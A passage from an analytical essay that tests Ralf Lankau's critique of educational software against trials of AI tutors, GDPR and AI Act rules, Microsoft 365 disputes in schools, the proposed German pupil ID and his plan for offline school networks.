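Schulz (2022) connects Skinner with the present in another way, without tracing the link through Wiener. *Technokratie und Freiheit* places Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, about a community run on behaviourist principles, in a tradition of technical steering that began with the utopias of Thomas More's time and continues in the digital age. The novel appeared in 1948, the same year as Wiener's book.

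Lankau calls both theories too simple to explain learning beyond reflex and drill, and says that both had failed by the 1970s, when schools gave up programmed learning and its language labs. If he is right, software built on them should steer pupils rather badly, which conflicts with his fear that it steers them too well. He could reply that a program may capture a child's attention without teaching her much, as the points in Antolin do. But then he needs separate evidence for two claims, that the software controls pupils and that they learn little from it.

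### Fixed in advance, or beyond anyone's knowledge

In the 2023 essay, Lankau makes two claims about software that can't both be true of the same program. He writes that programmers must determine every conceivable action beforehand, or the system may crash. He later writes that not even the developers know what criteria ChatGPT uses to calculate its results.

The first claim describes older teaching programs fairly well. If bettermarks chooses exercises by fixed rules, somebody wrote those rules, and a pupil who asks a question that person didn't foresee gets no useful reply. Lankau goes too far when he adds in 2024 that such systems can only distinguish "right" from "wrong". Computers store everything in zeros and ones, but they can still represent values in between, such as an estimate of 0.775.

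The claim doesn't fit tutors that use a language model. Developers choose the training data and write general instructions, but nobody writes the individual replies. OpenAI and Google added study modes to their chatbots in summer 2025, with instructions for the model to ask guiding questions before it gives a solution. A pupil can now photograph her working, ask why she can't add the denominators, and get an explanation that deals with her mistake. If she disagrees, she can say so and get a reasoned answer. Lankau's sentence about discussions with machines was reasonable for the programs of the 1950s but is wrong about the tutors of 2026. He can still object that a chatbot bears no responsibility for the child.

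His second claim fits these tutors better, though it is too sweeping. Developers know how a language model computes each piece of text, and they can test how it behaves. They usually can't tell from its billions of weights why it produced one explanation rather than another, and they can't guarantee the next one. In 2025 Lankau added that the systems add every input to the data they use for later queries and make more errors the longer people use them. But a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. A company may train a later model on users' conversations, but newer models have generally been more accurate.

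A ministry approving teaching materials can check a fixed program exercise by exercise, but it can only sample what a generative tutor will say. Lankau's demand that pupils be able to rely on what they are taught is therefore a stronger argument against the newer software, even though the thermostat comparison fits it less well.

### Trials of tutoring software

In these essays Lankau relies heavily on studies of school closures during the pandemic. During the closures, pupils lost their teachers' presence, their classmates and their daily routine all at once, so the studies provide little evidence about a tutoring program in an otherwise normal school, and randomised trials are more informative.

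In an older trial, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*, John Pane and colleagues (2014) compared a mathematics course that included knowledge-tracing software with the usual courses in 147 American schools. They found no gain in the first year. In the second, the high schools using the course gained about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The software was meant to take up about two lessons in five, with a teacher leading the others, so the trial can't show what the software would achieve alone.

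In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested generative AI tutors with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to one of three groups for four maths sessions. One group practised with books and notes, another with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and the third with a version of GPT-4 that had teachers' advice on each problem and instructions to give hints instead of solutions. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

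During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the hint-giving tutor by 127 percent, compared with books and notes. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used neither. The tutor largely removed this harm, but its users did no better than the pupils with books. The chatbot users' lower exam scores are good evidence for what Lankau calls the prevention of learning. The tutor users' results suggest that a model's instructions matter a great deal, since both groups used GPT-4, and that large gains in practice can lead to no gain in the exam. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and better models may produce different results.

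A smaller trial, with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, comes closer to his ideal of dialogue. Google's LearnLM team and the British company Eedi reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Pupils who got stuck on a maths problem chatted with either a human tutor or Google's model, and a human tutor checked the model's messages before sending them. The tutors approved 76 percent of the model's drafts with little or no change and praised its Socratic questions. On new problems from the next topic, 66.2 percent of the pupils helped by the model succeeded, compared with 60.7 percent of those helped by tutors alone.

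The sample was small, the companies were testing their own product, and a person supervised every message. But pupils who had only drilled one type of problem would have had little advantage on a new topic, so the result counts against the view that such software can only drill pupils. All three trials measured correct answers in mathematics, which Lankau considers too narrow a measure of learning. Researchers could test what he cares about most by having pupils from each group defend their solutions aloud to a class that disagrees with them.

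## Pupils' rights and the school IT he would accept

Lankau's legal case doesn't depend on how the trials of tutoring software turn out, because a program that teaches well can still violate a child's rights. He starts from the purpose of data protection, writing on a slide for his April 2026 talk that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, protects basic rights and not data. Bettina Gayk, the data protection commissioner of North Rhine-Westphalia (LDI NRW), opens her report for 2025, the *31. Bericht*, with nearly the same sentence. She adds that data about people are an instrument of power, and that data protection is meant to limit this power.

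The basic right at stake is *informational self-determination*, the German constitutional right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. The Federal Constitutional Court formulated it in its 1983 judgment on a planned census. *Verfassungs- und völkerrechtlicher Rahmen für ein bundesweites Bildungsverlaufsregister* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), explains how far the right reaches. No personal data are trivial, because computers can combine harmless details into something revealing. Collecting, storing, using and passing on data each interfere with the right separately, and each needs a law that permits it and a public interest that outweighs the intrusion. A state school may therefore keep records, but the right restricts what it may record.

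Lankau's objection that minors in the school's care can't trade away their data is strong here, because school is compulsory and a pupil can't leave a platform her class uses. He also argued in 2019 that profiles can become so large, and so opaque even to computer scientists, that nobody can still guarantee the right.

How much of a system people can inspect and understand depends on the system. A teacher can read the list of "knowledge gaps" in bettermarks and delete an entry. Nobody can fully explain a language model's answer, but a pupil can still find out which data the operator has stored, who received them and when they will be deleted. An operator that hides these facts violates her right to know them, even if its software is simple.

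### What the law asks of a school

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. For a state school, this is usually its public task, as defined in its state's school act. The school may use the data only for the purpose it has set, may collect no more than it needs, and must delete them afterwards. If a maths program stores a pupil's answers to choose the next exercise, the supplier can't use them to advertise tutoring to the parents. The school remains responsible when a company runs the software, and must be able to prove that it complies.

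Lankau wrote in 2019 that, under Article 8 of the GDPR, nobody may store data on children under 16 without their parents' consent, but this is a misreading. Article 8 sets an age limit for online services that address children directly and rely on consent. A school that records marks relies on the school act rather than consent, and parents can't opt out of the class register.

Consent matters where the school act doesn't cover a use of data, but it must be voluntary. According to the GDPR, it rarely is when a public authority asks for it. Parents have no free choice if their child has to sit in the corridor when they refuse to sign, so the school has to offer the child an equivalent way to take part. The requirement that consent be voluntary supports Lankau better than Article 8 does, because a parent's signature can't legalise software that the whole class has to use. Lankau similarly demands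 that no school force pupils or teachers to use digital devices where other media exist.

In the same text he lists the questions a school should be able to answer: who stores what, for what purpose and for how long, who has access, and who can change it. These questions summarise the GDPR's requirements well. But his conclusion, that schools should come off the internet until they have legally binding answers, goes further than the law. The GDPR applies to each use of data separately, so a school that can answer the questions for its learning platform but not for a quiz app has to stop using the app. Disconnecting wouldn't end the school's duties either, because they also apply to essays stored on a local server.

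### Microsoft 365 in schools

Microsoft 365 combines Word and Excel with email, cloud storage and the video program Teams. Baden-Württemberg's education ministry wanted to include it in a platform for the state's schools and ran a pilot from autumn 2020 to spring 2021. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2022), a press release from the state's data protection commissioner, the ministry had worked with Microsoft on a version with fewer functions, meant to comply with the law as far as possible.

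The commissioner's staff tested this version in February 2021 and found connections to more than 250 hosts in simple trials. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Kursorische, technisch-organisatorische Prüfung von Microsoft Office 365* (2021) lists "extensive, opaque data flows" as the first possible defect. The number of hosts doesn't show what the program sent, since a large cloud service spreads ordinary functions over many computers. But a school has to account for these flows, which it can't do if even the regulator can't follow them.

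On 7 May 2021 the commissioner, Stefan Brink, advised schools against using the tested version (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *Bildungsplattform BW*, 2021). A year later the ministry wrote to schools that it had accepted his advice and was examining alternatives (Kultusministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2022). It also mentioned telemetry data, automatic reports on how a program is running, which leave the program for unknown purposes. This is close to what Lankau calls the back channel. Brink's office planned to approach about 40 schools individually and help them find other software. The regulator thus stopped the plan without the lawsuit that Lankau was waiting for in 2016, and the schools stayed online.

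Better evidence has since come from Austria, where the privacy group noyb brought two complaints on behalf of a pupil. In October 2025 the data protection authority found that Microsoft had violated her right of access to her data. In January 2026 it decided that the company had unlawfully placed tracking cookies on her devices, and gave it four weeks to stop. According to noyb (2026), Microsoft's own documentation says that these cookies analyse user behaviour and serve advertising. The school and the Austrian education ministry said they hadn't known about the cookies. Microsoft told AFP that it was reviewing the decision and that its education software met the required standards. The case confirms that data can leave a school without the school's knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone used the data to compute the pupil's personality.

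On 14 November 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia's education ministry nevertheless launched KI-Skilling.NRW, a programme with Microsoft to train teachers in AI. News4teachers' *Schulministerium bietet mit Microsoft KI-Schulung für Lehrer an* (2025) reported that the ministry had left out Gayk, the state's commissioner, despite her warnings to schools about Microsoft's products. In answers to schools and universities, her office, LDI NRW, had advised against products whose legality nobody can judge with certainty. Training teachers doesn't send pupils' data to Microsoft, so the programme doesn't directly conflict with that advice, but it may get teachers used to tools that their schools then struggle to justify.

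Germany has neither banned Microsoft 365 from all schools nor cleared it for them. In November 2022 the federal and state data protection authorities jointly found that users couldn't prove they were running it lawfully. More recent decisions have been more favourable to Microsoft. The company blog Cyberwerksuite reports that the EU's own data protection supervisor closed a case about the European Commission's use of the software in July 2025, after the Commission had made changes. In November 2025 Hesse's data protection commissioner concluded that authorities and companies there could use it lawfully under certain conditions. In *Microsoft 365 aus Sicht einer Aufsichtsbehörde*, Freude, who heads the technical department at Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, answers the question of whether lawful use is possible with "It depends!"

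The answer can also change when Microsoft revises the contract, which it last did on 1 November 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *Microsoft 365*. bildungsklick's *Bayerischer Elternverband fordert Strategie für digitale Souveränität* reports that an outage hit Outlook and Teams worldwide eleven days later, and that the Bavarian parents' association called for a strategy for digital sovereignty. Even a perfect data protection contract wouldn't have kept lessons running during the outage.

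### Emotions, fingerprints and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses one of Lankau's fears by prohibiting, since 2 February 2025, AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data such as facial expressions, voice and typing rhythm, but not from the content of a text. A school therefore can't use a camera to detect boredom in pupils' faces, but it may still use a chatbot that infers frustration from a pupil's messages.

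The Act also classes some uses as high-risk. Deutscher Bundestag's *Transparenz- und Erklärbarkeitsanforderungen der KI-Verordnung und der Datenschutzgrundverordnung beim Einsatz von KI* (2025) lists those that concern education:

- deciding who gets into a school or which school they go to
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a pupil's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
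- watching for cheating in exams

The second use covers much of what Lankau objects to. The law doesn't ban it, but suppliers must document how the system works, explain its limits and enable people to supervise it. A system can avoid being classed as high-risk if it only supports a teacher's judgement, but not if it profiles people. The Act doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, so simple programs may fall outside it. If bettermarks chooses its exercises by such rules, these duties don't apply to it, even though it steers pupils.

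High-risk systems must log events automatically so that somebody can later reconstruct what went wrong. This duty conflicts with Lankau's wish for as little data as possible, but a pupil who wants to challenge an automated mark will need some record of how the system arrived at it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in education. The ban on reading pupils' emotions already applies.

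Biometric systems are still rare in German schools. *Zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz im Bildungsbereich* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) mentions early projects but calls them exceptions. American schools use surveillance systems to prevent shootings, and fingerprint scanners or face recognition when handing out lunch. A pilot project in eight primary schools in rural Zambia recorded attendance by fingerprint. Pupils and teachers found the method accurate and safe, and teachers thought it improved attendance.

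The research service also summarises a 2023 study by the American Civil Liberties Union, which found no verifiable data behind suppliers' claims about safety. A review of research reported that security technology can make people feel safer but can also lead them to censor themselves. Some schools abroad already have the cameras and microphones Lankau describes, so they are a real possibility, but they are not typical of German classrooms.

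### The pupil ID

In their 2025 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties, CDU, CSU and SPD, promised a national register of educational careers and a *pupil ID*, a number that would link each pupil's records across schools and years. They want to connect the ID later to the tax number or a future citizen number.

Lankau doesn't mention the ID in his April 2026 slides, but in 2019 he wrote that merging data from the different stages of someone's education was not the task of educational institutions. His argument applies to the plan even if no company profits from it.

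Supporters of the register want to learn what becomes of pupils. Most official statistics count pupils in a given year but can't follow them from school to training and work. According to the research service's analysis of the register, completed on 18 May 2026, the statistical offices would combine data they already collect. The federal education ministry told the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation that has published a study of the plan, that it didn't intend to add data on performance. The foundation says the purpose should be fairer chances, greater well-being and better results for pupils.

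Statisticians further argue that without an ID number, they would have to match records by name and other personal details. Errors become more likely the more often someone changes school or course, so the statistics would be least reliable for the children with the most difficult school careers. An ID can also protect pupils, because it lets offices link records while keeping names separate.

Karin Prien, now the federal education minister, went further in a joint proposal with fellow education politicians Stefanie Hubig and Theresa Schopper. They suggested that an ID could also document a child's language tests, need for support and help already received, so that school teams could coordinate their work. Critics fear that pupils would face more pressure and have to adapt to the system. A child who changes school might also arrive with a label that her new teachers would not have given her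 themselves.

These plans need different laws. The Constitutional Court gives statistics more freedom, since nobody can know in advance every question that researchers will ask. In return, the offices must separate names from the other data, delete them as early as possible and keep the individual records sealed off. They may not send data on identifiable people back to the authorities that deal with those people. If a school used the register to decide what help a particular pupil should get, the register would lose this freedom and would need a precise purpose fixed by law.

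The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages give no final verdict on the register because its design is still open. Their analysis also leaves out the GDPR. They think a constitutional version is possible and that educational data alone would probably not amount to a forbidden catalogue of someone's personality, but linking the register to other databases would need careful checking. The planned connection to a tax or citizen number therefore deserves more suspicion than a number used only for school statistics.

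### A school network without a back channel

Lankau has long had a plan for school IT alongside his objections. The 2019 statement contains an early version, he devoted a paper to alternative school infrastructure in 2020, and the slides of April 2026 repeat the main demands. Programs and files would stay on the school's offline network. When a class finishes a film or a school newspaper, the teacher or the responsible pupils would approve it for publication through one separate computer with internet access.

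Lankau wants the school to own the devices. He has a good legal reason, since a head teacher is responsible for data generated in lessons but has no control over a pupil's private phone. He also wants cables instead of Wi-Fi, partly because he believes Wi-Fi radiation harms health. The Federal Office for Radiation Protection sees no proven harm below the legal limits, but his data protection argument doesn't depend on the health claim.

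The chatbot telli is a useful test of his demands because it comes from the public sector. FWU, a media institute owned by the sixteen states, develops it as part of a joint project on adaptive learning. According to its list of notices, Schulministerium NRW (2025) announced telli to schools on 4 December 2025, three weeks after the Microsoft training began.

| Lankau's demand | How telli compares |
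|---|---|
| Open source | FWU publishes the program's code, but some of the language models behind it are commercial |
| School-owned devices | It runs in a browser, so the school can choose the device |
| Local servers | No, many schools share a central service |
| Minimal data | It can answer without a pupil's name, but it receives whatever pupils type |
| Deletion | The law requires it, but the school depends on the operator to do it |
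| Transparent algorithms | Only in part, since nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights |
| No back channel | No, every question has to travel to a server |
| No profiling of minors | A chat needs no profile, but an adaptive tutor does |

Lankau's demand for no back channel, taken literally, rules out any online service, including one the states run for pupils' benefit. The demand makes more sense as a ban on operators using the data for their own ends, and a public chatbot can comply with such a ban under a suitable contract. Schools could also meet the literal demand by running an open model on their own server, though the model's workings would remain opaque.

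The main practical objection to Lankau's plan is that thousands of schools would each need someone to update the server, back it up and fix it when it fails. A teacher who does this in her free periods may leave pupils' data less secure than a state data centre would. Lankau keeps some costs down by choosing simple equipment, and in 2019 he put the price of a class set of small programmable computers at about 1,000 euros, but that doesn't include an administrator. States could share staff and software between schools while keeping the data in each school or district, which would preserve most of what he wants.

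The ban on profiling also has a drawback for struggling pupils. Lankau equates it with a ban on learning analytics, which would cover a list of the maths skills a child still lacks as well as a score for her personality. Without the list, a teacher with thirty pupils may take longer to notice that one of them never understood fractions. Lankau would spend the money on teachers instead of technology. Many parents would probably prefer that too, but he says in his own slides that Germany has been short of teachers for more than 35 years, so money alone won't provide enough of them soon. A rule could let the school keep the list of skills for a short time and forbid the supplier to use it for anything else. That would protect the child and still let her teacher see where she needs help.
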